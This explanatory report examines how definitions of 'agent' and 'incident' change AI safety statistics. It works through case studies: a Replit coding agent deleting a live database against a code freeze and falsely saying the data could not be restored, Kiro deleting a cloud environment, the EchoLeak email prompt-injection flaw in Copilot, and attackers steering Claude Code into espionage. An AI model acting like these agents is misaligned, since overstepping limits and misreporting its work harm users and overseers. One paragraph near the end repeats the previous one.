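# How the definition of "agent" changes AI incident and deployment statistics

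## What counts as an agent, and how a safety statistic is built

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or devices toward a goal. For example, a coding agent edits files and runs programs, and a robotaxi steers a car. Researchers count the incidents in which agents do harm, survey firms publish the share of companies that use them, and developers and regulators estimate how risky they are. All of these numbers depend on which systems people count as agents and how much they think each system did on its own, so people who decide these questions differently get different numbers.

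Two collections of agent failures from 2026 define "agent" differently and keep very different shares of their candidate cases. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define an agent broadly, as a system that perceives inputs, reasons over them with some autonomy, and acts toward goals that a user sets. They drew 950 candidates from two public incident databases and kept 695, or 73%. One was a February 2023 conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) require an agent to plan and execute tools, and they exclude self-driving cars and robots. They kept 62 of 363 candidates, or 17%. The definition cannot explain the whole gap, because the two teams started from different candidate lists and applied other rules as well. But the second collection would probably leave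 out the Bing conversation, and it excludes all robotaxi crashes, however severe.

### The textbook agent and the thermostat

Concern about the meaning of "agent" predates language models. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) traces the word in AI research to a 1973 paper and quotes two researchers who warned in 1995 that it might become "a noise term".

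The widest definition in common use comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* applies the word to anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, such as motors, a screen or a network connection. A pocket calculator qualifies because it perceives "2 + 2 =" and acts by displaying 4, though Russell and Norvig add that viewing it this way would hardly help anyone understand it. They say the concept is a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents, but anyone who builds a dataset of agents has to make that division.

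Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, tried to distinguish agents from ordinary programs. They pointed out that if "environment" means whatever supplies input and receives output, the textbook definition makes every program an agent. Under their own definition, an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and acts so as to affect what it will sense later. A payroll program doesn't qualify because its output does not normally change what it reads next, and because it runs once and then waits until someone calls it again. A spell checker that the user starts by hand fails for the same reasons, while one that runs continuously and corrects text as the user types might qualify. Whether a system is an agent also depends on its surroundings, so a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in a dark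 room.

A thermostat passes all of these tests. It senses the temperature and switches the heating, which changes the temperature it senses next, and it runs continuously. Franklin and Graesser accepted this and conceded that their class of agents was too large to be useful. They proposed adding properties, such as learning or communication, to define narrower classes for particular purposes. Most later definitions have done this, though they rarely add the same properties.

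### Agency by degrees

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, gave up the yes-or-no question. They name four characteristics that make a system more agentic, particularly in combination:

- underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to reach it;
- directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a human in between;
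- goal-directedness: how far it behaves as if it were pursuing a quantifiable objective;
- long-term planning: how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

Their example is a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the review. A more agentic system is given only the topic and finds and compiles the papers itself. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a register of agent products, borrowed these four characteristics instead of using a definition.

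*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) turns the idea of degrees into scores, grading a system from 0 to 5 on autonomy (how far it acts without outside direction), efficacy (how much it can change its environment), goal complexity (from one direct aim to many interlocking subgoals) and generality (how many kinds of task it handles). The efficacy score comes from a grid that combines the size of a system's impact with the kind of environment it acts in. A system that can only observe gets 0 in every environment. One with minor impact gets 1 in a simulation, 2 where people must carry out what it suggests and 3 in the physical world, and each step up in impact adds a point. Read literally, the grid gives a thermostat a 3, the same score as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, with tools such as browser control. The thermostat's score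 suggests that the grid needs refinement, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say themselves when they present it as a heuristic.

The paper scores four systems, including AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. The two language models in the set are now old, but the scores still show how a cut-off changes which systems count as agents. If an agent must score at least 3 on autonomy, AlphaGo, Claude with tools and Waymo's robotaxi qualify, and ChatGPT-3.5 does not. If the same threshold applies to efficacy instead, AlphaGo drops out because a Go board is a simulated environment. If it applies to generality, Waymo also drops out and ChatGPT-3.5 comes in. Graded scores describe systems better than a yes-or-no label, but whoever counts the agents must still choose a threshold. The scores also describe a whole system rather than a model, so the same model can have a different profile when developers change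 its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act.

### Autonomy and the role of the user

Definitions of "autonomy" also differ. Russell and Norvig consider a system autonomous to the extent that it relies on what it perceives and learns rather than on its designer's prior knowledge. Chan and colleagues cite a definition from robotics, the ability to operate for a long period without a human operator. A factory robot that repeats a fixed routine all night has almost no autonomy under Russell and Norvig's definition but a great deal under the robotics one. Chan and colleagues say such a robot has no agency, because its actions affect only the product it is making.

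Safety tracking mostly needs a measure close to the robotics sense of autonomy, which is how much a system does between one point of human involvement and the next. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades this by the role left to the user. Its running example is a request to research the economic impact of generative AI.

- Level 1, operator. The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search queries or summarises a report on request.
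- Level 2, collaborator. User and agent share a plan and divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time.
- Level 3, consultant. The agent leads and asks for preferences and direction. The user can comment, pause it or request changes, but may have no way to take the controls.
- Level 4, approver. The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a sign-off on a consequential step.
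- Level 5, observer. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

The model, its tools and the computer stay the same across all five versions. The central argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run unattended for weeks, though it can affect very little. An agent with dozens of tools may stop and ask the user at every turn.

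*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the agents that organisations build in-house, has adopted these levels. It places them in a series of similar scales that began with ten levels of automation for undersea teleoperation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy scale from another in that series, the car industry's levels of driving automation. Their fourth level, at which the system can perform every task by itself in certain circumstances, is not equivalent to Feng and colleagues' Level 4, at which the user does little except approve.

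If the level depends on design, a product and an event involving it can have different levels. Suppose a coding agent comes with approval prompts and a user turns them off. A product register would probably list the agent at Level 4, while the record of a subsequent accident should put it nearer Level 5. Wang and colleagues coded events rather than products, based on the role people actually held at the moment of failure. They used only two bands, low and high, because incident reports rarely contain enough detail for a finer scale.

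Measuring an agent's level also involves an arbitrary choice of threshold. Feng and colleagues propose a test in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and a standby user then helps a little more in each round until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed, which in turn depends on the success rate chosen. An agent that completes 80% of the tasks alone is at Level 5 if the tester requires 75%, and at Level 4 or below if the tester requires 90%.

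### What companies mean by the word

Companies that sell agents do not agree on a definition either. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, give two current examples. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic describes them as "systems where LLMs [large language models] dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". OpenAI's definition is based on the result for the user and does not specify the technology, while Anthropic's is based on who controls the process and assumes a language model.

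In March 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published a broader comparison, *Lost in Definition*. It sorts leading firms' definitions by seven features: autonomy, reliance on a language model, learning from feedback, memory, planning or reasoning, collaboration with people or other systems, and perception of the environment. All the firms require autonomy, but they differ in how much weight they give each of the other six features, or in whether they mention it at all.

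The companies agree less about autonomy than they appear to. IBM and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describe a spectrum that starts with simple reactive agents, which follow strict rules. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, so IBM counts a program that follows fixed rules as an agent but not a chatbot that can discuss almost anything. The consultancy McKinsey appears to include chatbots, since it tells readers who have asked a model for a sonnet that they already know a rudimentary agent. CSIS limits its finding to the company material it reviewed and goes on to propose its own classification.

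The term "agentic AI" can also mislead anyone comparing statistics, because many writers use it interchangeably with "AI agents" while others distinguish the two. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reviewed existing usage in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026). Its summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, defines AI agents as systems that perceive and act with a degree of autonomy and use tools as needed, whereas agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that divide up complex work over longer periods. By these definitions, a coding agent working alone is an AI agent but not agentic AI.

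### Four systems under eight definitions

The table below applies the definitions to four familiar systems. An asterisk marks a verdict or score that the source itself gives for the system or a closely related one. The other entries come from applying the source's wording, and some are debatable.

| Definition | Thermostat | Chatbot with search | Coding agent | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
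| Russell and Norvig, *Intelligent Agents* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes* |
| Franklin and Graesser | Yes* | Doubtful: it stops after each answer | Yes, while it runs | Yes |
| Chan and colleagues | Barely agentic | More agentic than a search engine* | Strongly agentic | Strongly agentic |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality) | 1, 3, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 3, 3* (ChatGPT-3.5, without search) | 3, 3, 4, 3* (Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools) | 4, 4, 4, 2* (Waymo) |
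| Bent | No: no multi-step planning | No, if it only maps questions to answers* | Yes, if it keeps track of state between sessions | Yes |
| Anthropic, as Lassiter and Bent quote it | No | Yes, if the model directs the search | Yes | No, unless a language model drives |
| Telukunta and colleagues | No | Doubtful | Yes | No* |
| Feng and colleagues (autonomy level) | None: it contains no AI model | 1* | 1 to 5, depending on settings | 4 or 5 |

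Bent's definition is the strictest general one in the table. It requires an agent to have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and remember the environment's state between interactions.

Every definition includes coding agents, at least in some configurations. Whether a thermostat is an agent matters mostly to philosophers, since nobody records thermostats in AI incident databases. Statistics change more when a definition includes chatbots or cars. Chatbots have so many users that including them greatly increases any measure of use, while including cars adds crashes, injuries and a separate body of research. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) shows a similar effect in a literature review. It began with about 995 papers on AI governance and excluded 552 because they dealt with physical autonomous devices such as vehicles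 and drones. It also quotes Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI, which states that "there is no consensus on what defines an agent". Lawmakers elsewhere have written their own definitions for other purposes.

### Incidents and hazards

A safety statistic also depends on what counts as an incident. The most widely shared definition comes from the OECD, which published it in May 2024 and restates it in *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal obligations, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident.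 For example, it would be an incident if a coding agent deleted a company's customer records, but a hazard if someone stopped the agent before it did so.

The OECD definition covers AI systems in general, so counting agent incidents also requires a test for what counts as an agent. Not everyone uses the OECD definition, either. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and its own working definition includes both harm and near misses. A count based on that working definition would include the narrowly stopped deletion, which a count of OECD incidents leaves out.

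Even when the definition is fixed, the count depends on how it is applied. The OECD's monitor starts with clusters of news articles about the same event. Language models label each cluster as an incident, a hazard or unrelated, then label the individual articles, and the event gets the most common label among its articles. If two of three articles about an incident are labelled as hazards, the event is recorded as a hazard. The monitor collects articles for four days, and the OECD warns that later coverage is likely to be recorded as a separate event. The counting unit, or what adds one to the total, is therefore a burst of press coverage, which usually but not always corresponds to one real-world event.

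### Rates

A count alone cannot show how risky agents are. Forty incidents is alarming if people used agents a thousand times and reassuring if they used them a billion times. A rate corrects for this:

rate = number of incidents ÷ exposure

Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened, in units such as sessions, actions or miles driven.

Incident databases supply the numerator of an incident rate but almost never the denominator. The Agent Incident Registry of Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) holds 487 records of agent-related events. In 336 of them a generative AI system acted as an agent, and 81 of those, or 24%, involved realized harm, meaning that a real party suffered a real consequence. Kumar and colleagues say this share describes the composition of the collection, not the chance that an agent will cause harm. Many of the records are security disclosures and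 research demonstrations, which overwhelmingly show harm that was possible but that nobody suffered, and no record exists of the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

When exposure data exist, they must cover the same systems as the incident count. In an invented example, a country has 100 agent incidents in 10 million sessions under a broad definition that includes chatbots with search. Under a narrow definition that covers only systems that plan and use tools, it has 40 incidents in 1 million sessions.

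| Invented figures | Broad exposure: 10 million sessions | Narrow exposure: 1 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Broad count: 100 incidents | 10 per million | 100 per million (mismatch) |
| Narrow count: 40 incidents | 4 per million (mismatch) | 40 per million |

The rates of 10 and 40 are both correct, but they cover different sets of systems. The rates of 4 and 100 are meaningless because each divides incidents from one set of systems by usage of another. This mistake is easy to make by accident. An analyst who takes incidents from a news database with a wide definition of "agent", and usage from a company that reports only its tool-using product, will get something like the rate of 100. The same country can appear to have any of these four rates in the same year, and the highest is 25 times the lowest.

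A matched broad rate can still mislead when the mix of systems changes. In the example, the systems that only the broad definition covers account for the remaining 60 incidents in 9 million sessions, or about 6.7 per million. If the tool-using systems grow from a tenth of all sessions to half, while the total stays at 10 million and each group's rate stays the same, they will have 200 incidents and the others about 33. The broad rate then rises from 10 to about 23 per million, although no system has become more dangerous to use.

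The unit of exposure matters as much as the definition. A chatbot session may involve a couple of actions, while a coding agent's session may involve hundreds. Suppose the tool-using systems average 200 actions per session and the others average 2. The original 40 incidents then occur over 200 million actions, or 0.2 per million, and the other 60 occur over 18 million actions, or about 3.3 per million. The tool-using systems therefore have six times the incident rate of the others per session, but about one seventeenth of it per action.

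## Four incidents that different definitions classify differently

To count an event as an agent incident, someone has to decide whether the system was an agent, whether it acted, whether it caused what followed, and whether anyone was harmed. Four widely reported events from 2025 get different combinations of answers.

### Replit: a deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. He had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to screenshots that SFist (2025) describes.

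Lemkin had therefore approved the coding work in general and forbidden this step. But the freeze was evidently only an instruction, since the agent could still run the commands. Lemkin intended to be an approver on Feng and colleagues' scale, signing off on consequential steps, but he was an observer for this one because he learned of it only afterwards.

The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", and the press repeated this. Its explanation is weak evidence of why it deleted the data, because it also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, and he then did. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion itself and called it "unacceptable".

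This is an agent incident under almost any definition. Kumar and colleagues code it as realized harm by a semi-autonomous system. In the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported AI harms, an automated classifier gives the main cause of *Incident 1152* as "AI". The severity is less clear. The OECD's monitor also labelled the event an incident, but its AI-generated explanation, in *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), mentions "permanent data loss". Lemkin got the data back, though he lost time and some trust in the product. A researcher who graded severity from the monitor's text would rate the event too high.

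### EchoLeak: a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other Office programs. Researchers at the security company Aim Security showed that an outsider could make Copilot disclose a company's internal data by sending an email, without the recipient clicking on anything. They devised the attack in January 2025 and Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, according to BleepingComputer's *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025) reported no known case of a compromised customer.

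It is debatable whether Copilot was an agent here. Kumar and colleagues give it their lowest autonomy label, "assistant", because the user had started the interaction and Copilot had no continuing task. Russell and Norvig's textbook definition would easily include it, but Telukunta and colleagues' requirement that an agent plan and execute tools might exclude it. In a real attack, though, the user would have asked only an ordinary question about work, and Copilot would have disclosed the data without any person choosing to disclose it.

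Most classifications depend on whether harm occurred. Under the OECD definition, EchoLeak is a hazard because it could plausibly have led to harm. The AI Incident Database uses the word "issue" for harm that has yet to occur or be detected, and it does not class an unexploited vulnerability as an incident. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) normally excludes security demonstrations that harmed nobody. It does admit near harm, in which something outside the system stopped a chain of events that was already heading towards harm. EchoLeak does not qualify as near harm, since no attacker is known to have started such a chain. Wang and colleagues would also leave it out, because they exclude cases in which the agent caused no actual failure or harm.

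People and software apply these rules unevenly, even though the rules are clearly written. In 2024, researchers including Johann Rehberger found other flaws in Copilot that could expose private data. The AI-generated explanation in the OECD monitor's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024) describes that work as a "realized" attack, although the entry's summary mentions only privacy violations that could follow. If the monitor's software had treated EchoLeak the same way, it would have classified EchoLeak as an incident instead of a hazard.

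The evidence shows only that no harm was documented. The finding of no harm comes from Microsoft, and Aim Security said an attack could take data without the user's awareness, so victims would have been unlikely to report one.

### Kiro: one outage and two accounts of its cause

In mid-December 2025, AWS customers in part of mainland China lost access for about 13 hours to Cost Explorer, which shows them their cloud spending. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times (*Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, February 2026) that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them. The engineers would normally have asked a second person to approve the changes, but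 they did not.

Amazon blamed user error. It told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". In a public reply the next day, Amazon said a misconfigured role had caused the problem and argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with manual work. It added that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had asked about it.

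Amazon and the newspaper's sources agree that an agent was involved but disagree about whether it was the cause. Amazon called it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", and neither of its statements denies that Kiro deleted the environment.

Atherton and McGregor ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in substantially the same way without the AI system. If the newspaper's sources are right, it probably would not have, because another tool or an engineer working by hand might well have chosen a less drastic repair. By the same test, the permissions were also a cause, because a second engineer reviewing the plan would probably have stopped it. The outage needed both Kiro's choice and the missing check, so each side can point to a real cause. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have made the same mistake, but that does not show that a person would have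 made it.

The AI Incident Database requires only that a system played an important role, and Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to read "implicated" as "solely responsible". Kiro meets that standard on either account. Counting only events in which the agent was the main cause requires a further judgement. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026), an automated classifier made that judgement and chose "AI", even though the record also describes Amazon's objection. The field it filled in records which entity the reports present as the main cause, so it partly measures how journalists framed the story.

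Amazon also told the Financial Times that this was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". That distinction is hard to maintain, because the change went ahead without the usual human approval, which gave Kiro more autonomy in this event, whatever its default settings.

Retellings have also shifted the blame from the engineers to the agent. The Financial Times reported that the engineers did not require a second approval. Wang and colleagues write that Kiro "bypassed the two-person sign-off", and the OECD monitor's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) refers to "unauthorized changes". Someone classifying the event from either summary would conclude that the agent overrode a human control, but the original report describes people who left the control out.

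Even the number of events is disputed. Employees told the Financial Times about an earlier outage involving Amazon Q Developer, which the newspaper describes as a chatbot that helps engineers write code. Amazon told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the earlier one had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. Amazon then publicly called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". AWS had zero, one or two outages caused by agents, depending on whose account one accepts and whether a coding chatbot counts as an agent.

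None of these totals would include the much larger AWS outage of October 2025, which lasted 15 hours and took ChatGPT offline. Amazon attributed it to a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Such software would probably meet the textbook definition of an agent, but the statistics exclude it because nobody describes it as AI.

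Whether the December outage counts as harmful depends on the threshold for harm. The OECD monitor classifies it as disruption of critical infrastructure because many businesses depend on cloud computing. This reasoning is weak for a tool that displays costs, since Amazon said that computing, storage and databases kept running. Atherton and McGregor's guide normally excludes routine downtime that has no meaningful effect on anyone. The editors accepted the event into the database in April 2026, six months before the current version of the guide, and a strict reading of that version might exclude it.

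### GTG-1002: an agent that did what its operators wanted

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described an operation that the company had detected that September. Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-1002 and believes with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into attacking about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. According to TechTalks' *How Anthropic discovered and blocked an AI-orchestrated cyber attack* (2025), a small number of the attacks succeeded and the intruders stole data.

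Claude Code clearly acted as an agent. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that the attackers used AI "not just as an advisor" but to carry out the attacks. People chose the goal and stepped in at critical points. They made four to six key decisions in each campaign, according to an article listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1263*. That makes the operators approvers on Feng and colleagues' scale.

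The best-known figure from the case is that AI did 80–90% of the work, but sources differ on what the percentage covers. The Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* (2025) applies it to "tactical operations", while TechTalks applies it to the whole campaign. The difference matters because AI can carry out most of an operation's steps without making the key decisions. Suppose an operation has 1,000 steps and five decisions about whether to proceed. If AI carries out 850 of the steps and people make all five decisions, AI's share is 85% of the steps and none of the decisions, and neither figure is a general measure of autonomy.

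The estimate also comes from one company, which could observe what Claude did but probably saw less of the work people did elsewhere. Outside researchers questioned it, and the AI Incident Database lists a CyberScoop article about the campaign with the phrase "still required a ton of human work" in its headline. Their doubts affect the degree of autonomy more than the classification, since an agent that did half the work would still have been involved.

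GTG-1002 differs from the Replit and Kiro incidents mainly in that the agent served its operators' purpose. The database's automated classifier therefore gives the main cause as "Human" and the intent as "Intentional". The OECD's monitor, in *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), labels the campaign an AI incident because misuse of the system led directly to harm. These labels are compatible because the OECD definition covers harmful use as well as malfunction. GTG-1002 should therefore be included in a count of harm done with agents, but not in a count of agents that malfunctioned.

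The database's tags do not make this distinction. Its "AI agent systems" tag is on GTG-1002, Replit and the 2026 Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI models broke into a real company's systems during a test. In an August 2026 copy of the record, Kiro did not have the tag, so a search by tag would return GTG-1002, an espionage campaign, but miss Kiro, an outage in which an agent deleted part of its working environment.

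It did not apply the tag to the Kiro incident, at least in an August 2026 copy of the record. A search by tag would therefore return an espionage campaign but miss an outage in which an agent deleted part of its working environment.

The count for GTG-1002 also depends on the unit, with one campaign, about 30 targets and a handful of successful break-ins. The AI Incident Database has one record for it, supported by 34 reports. Atherton and McGregor's guide allows separate records for individual attacks within a campaign when someone has documented them independently, but Anthropic did not name the targets.

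### Involvement, cause and harm

In the table, an asterisk marks a label that the source itself gave. The other entries come from applying the source's rules or weighing the accounts above.

| Question or rule | Replit | EchoLeak | Kiro | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the system an agent? | Yes | Debatable | Yes | Yes |
| Did the agent act? | Yes | Only in a demonstration, as far as anyone knows | Yes, on the press account; Amazon concedes involvement | Yes, on most of the tactical work |
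| What had a person approved? | The coding task, but not the deletion | Nothing beyond an ordinary question | Certain changes, without a second reviewer | The goal and the key decisions |
| Was the agent the cause? | Yes, together with its access to live data | No harm to explain | Disputed | It was the means; people directed it |
| Was there harm? | Yes, though the data came back | None documented | Minor, and disputed | Yes |
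| OECD category | Incident* | Hazard | Incident* | Incident* |
| AI Incident Database category | Incident* | Issue | Incident* | Incident* |
| Main cause in that database | AI* | None recorded | AI* | Human* |
| Wang and colleagues' criteria | Included | Excluded | Included | Doubtful: the agent did what its users wanted |

Counting every event that involved an agent, including demonstrations, gives four incidents, or three if Copilot was only an assistant. Counting only events that caused harm gives three, or two if the Cost Explorer interruption is judged too minor to qualify. If the agent must also be the main cause, the count is two (Replit and Kiro) under the AI Incident Database's labels, or one (Replit) under Amazon's account.

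Amazon's reasoning could also exclude the Replit incident if applied consistently. Replit's agent could delete live data because it had access to the production database. Masad responded by separating that database from the one used for development, which he said would prevent such deletions "categorically". This was an access control failure, much like the one Amazon described. But Masad accepted responsibility for his company's product, while Amazon blamed the engineer who used its tool, so an incident database that relied on the companies' explanations would record two similar failures under different causes.

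## Two studies that counted agent incidents in public databases

In 2026, Telukunta and colleagues counted 62 agent incidents, and Wang and colleagues counted 695. Both teams drew on public databases whose curators had already decided what an AI incident is but had seldom recorded whether the AI was an agent. The teams had to decide that themselves, making the same several judgements that the Replit deletion and the Kiro outage required, hundreds of times and often from press reports.

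### What the databases admit

According to the AI Incident Database (AIID) page *Defining an “AI Incident”*, computer scientists and philosophers have never settled what AI is, so human editors accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules. The current rules, by Atherton and McGregor, require a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. The system does not have to be an agent. Because near harm qualifies, the editors admit some events that the OECD would call hazards. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights.

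The AI Incident Database (AIID) has an optional field for autonomy, which *Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak, 2023) lists among the details the database can hold. The field belongs to a taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. AIID's *CSETv1 Charts* define three levels. At Level 1 the system operates without simultaneous human oversight, at Level 2 a person watches and can override it in real time, and at Level 3 it makes suggestions that a person chooses whether to follow. Feng and colleagues' scale runs the other way, with Level 5 the most autonomous, so anyone who merged the two without converting the levels would confuse the most supervised systems with the least supervised.

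CSET's autonomy field is of little use for counting agents. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, CSET's taxonomy covered only 214 of the more than 750 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID), which has since roughly doubled. The field's levels also describe how closely people supervise a system, not whether it plans or uses tools. An unmonitored face-recognition camera and a coding agent that runs overnight without supervision both belong at Level 1. Wang and colleagues write that AIID does not record autonomy, which overlooks this field but is close to true for most records.

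Researchers can also use tags to find agent incidents in AIID, and Wang and colleagues included an "agentic" tag in their search. The October 2026 version of the editors' guide, which appeared after both teams had collected their data, reserves the tag "AI agent systems" for cases with evidence of consequential, multi-step execution. Neither access to tools nor a product's marketing is enough. Editors don't have to research missing system tags each time they revise an older record, so a future rise in tagged incidents could partly reflect more thorough tagging.

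AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, is another curated repository. On 17 June 2026, it held 2,249 records and AIID held 1,505. AIAAIC includes public controversies as well as harms, and Wang and colleagues report that it does not record autonomy.

The OECD's monitor, which neither team used, relies on software instead of editors. Its news supplier processes more than 150,000 articles a day and passes on events with AI-related tags, such as "machine learning" or "self-driving car". Language models then classify these events and add details. The details the OECD names include the type and severity of harm and the country, but not autonomy. The OECD puts the monitor's output at about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and an average of 30 in another. Even at the lower rate, the monitor would add more events in six months than AIID had accumulated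 by June 2026.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* takes its source data from the AI Incident Database (AIID) and adds classifications, so adding their totals together counts the same events twice. The tracker's national security view classifies incidents by autonomy and by the novelty and imminence of the threat. AIID displays labels from a related MIT taxonomy, which has no field for autonomy. Its *MIT* page lists "AI" as the main cause of 699 out of 988 incidents. That category includes systems that only generated harmful content, so 699 is not a count of agent incidents.

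### A narrow count: 62 incidents

Telukunta and colleagues built their collection to test a governance framework called CASE, which sorts failures into four layers, from the control of a single agent to the operation of a whole fleet. Besides planning and tool use, the team required an account of how the failure happened, which had to be independent or, if the company involved wrote it, include technical specifics. They excluded vehicles, robots, failures of a single model response, and attacks that researchers had tried only in benchmarks or simulations. But they included exploits demonstrated against a product in real use, so the total of 62 is not strictly a count of harms.

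AIID supplied 35 of the 62 incidents. Another 26 came from companies' post-mortems and researchers' disclosures, and one came from MIT's AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks that is separate from the tracker. There were 5 incidents in 2023, 9 in 2024, 37 in 2025 and 11 between January and July 2026. The 2026 pace is about 19 a year, half that of 2025, although Telukunta and colleagues describe the record as "accelerating". The slowdown may not be real, since detailed accounts can take months to appear.

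Language models did the first round of coding. Claude Opus 4.8 assessed all 363 candidates twice, using two wordings of the same instructions, and its results differed on 16 candidates. The team then gave one of the wordings to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, whose results differed from Claude's on 32 candidates.

The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

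kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Claude's two passes scored 0.83, while Claude and GPT-5.6-terra scored 0.643. The two models agreed on 331 of 363 candidates (91%), but their kappa is lower than that because both rejected most of the list, which makes chance agreement likely. Two coders who each rejected 85% of candidates at random would agree about 75% of the time. The models' agreement was 16 percentage points above that level, or about 64% of the 25 points between chance and perfect agreement.

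Most of the 32 disagreements were about whether the system had shown autonomous, multi-step behaviour. The models rarely disagreed about which layer had failed. Telukunta, the first author, settled every case and added 13 incidents that the Claude-only process had left out. The team later removed one of them because it involved a self-driving vehicle, which their rules excluded. These changes raised the total from 50 to 62, an increase of 24%.

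The 32 disagreements are only 9% of the candidates, but they equal 64% of the original 50 incidents. When few candidates qualify, even a modest rate of disagreement about which ones do can change the total substantially. If the team had stopped after the first check, they would have published a smaller total with a higher kappa, because a model that rereads a case tends to repeat its own interpretation of "agentic".

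Even the score of 0.643 is weak evidence that 62 is the right number, because both models applied the same written rules and one author settled the disputes. A team with a different definition of multi-step behaviour could have included a different set of the same 32 cases. The models also differed widely on which further layers had contributed to each failure. On average, only 17% of the secondary layers named by either model were named by both. The paper's headline finding, that 82% of failures involved more than one layer, depends on those secondary codes. Its confidence interval of 71% to 90% accounts for sample size but not for this disagreement.

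### A broad count: 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues studied how failures change as agents gain autonomy, so they needed low-autonomy cases for comparison. They treated agency as a matter of degree and included systems whose users took part at every step. Telukunta and colleagues' rules would exclude many of these systems.

They searched the 3,754 records in AIAAIC and AIID in three ways. First, they took product names from AIAAIC, checked more than 400 against their definition of an agent, and retrieved the incidents involving the 98 that met it. They then added records tagged "agentic" and records with "agent" or "bot" in the title. This produced 979 records, or 950 after they removed duplicates.

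In the first route, the team judged agency partly by product instead of by incident. The final collection includes a case in which ChatGPT invented articles and attributed them to the Guardian, so the team evidently accepted ChatGPT as an agent. Because ChatGPT is so widely used, that one decision can add many incidents.

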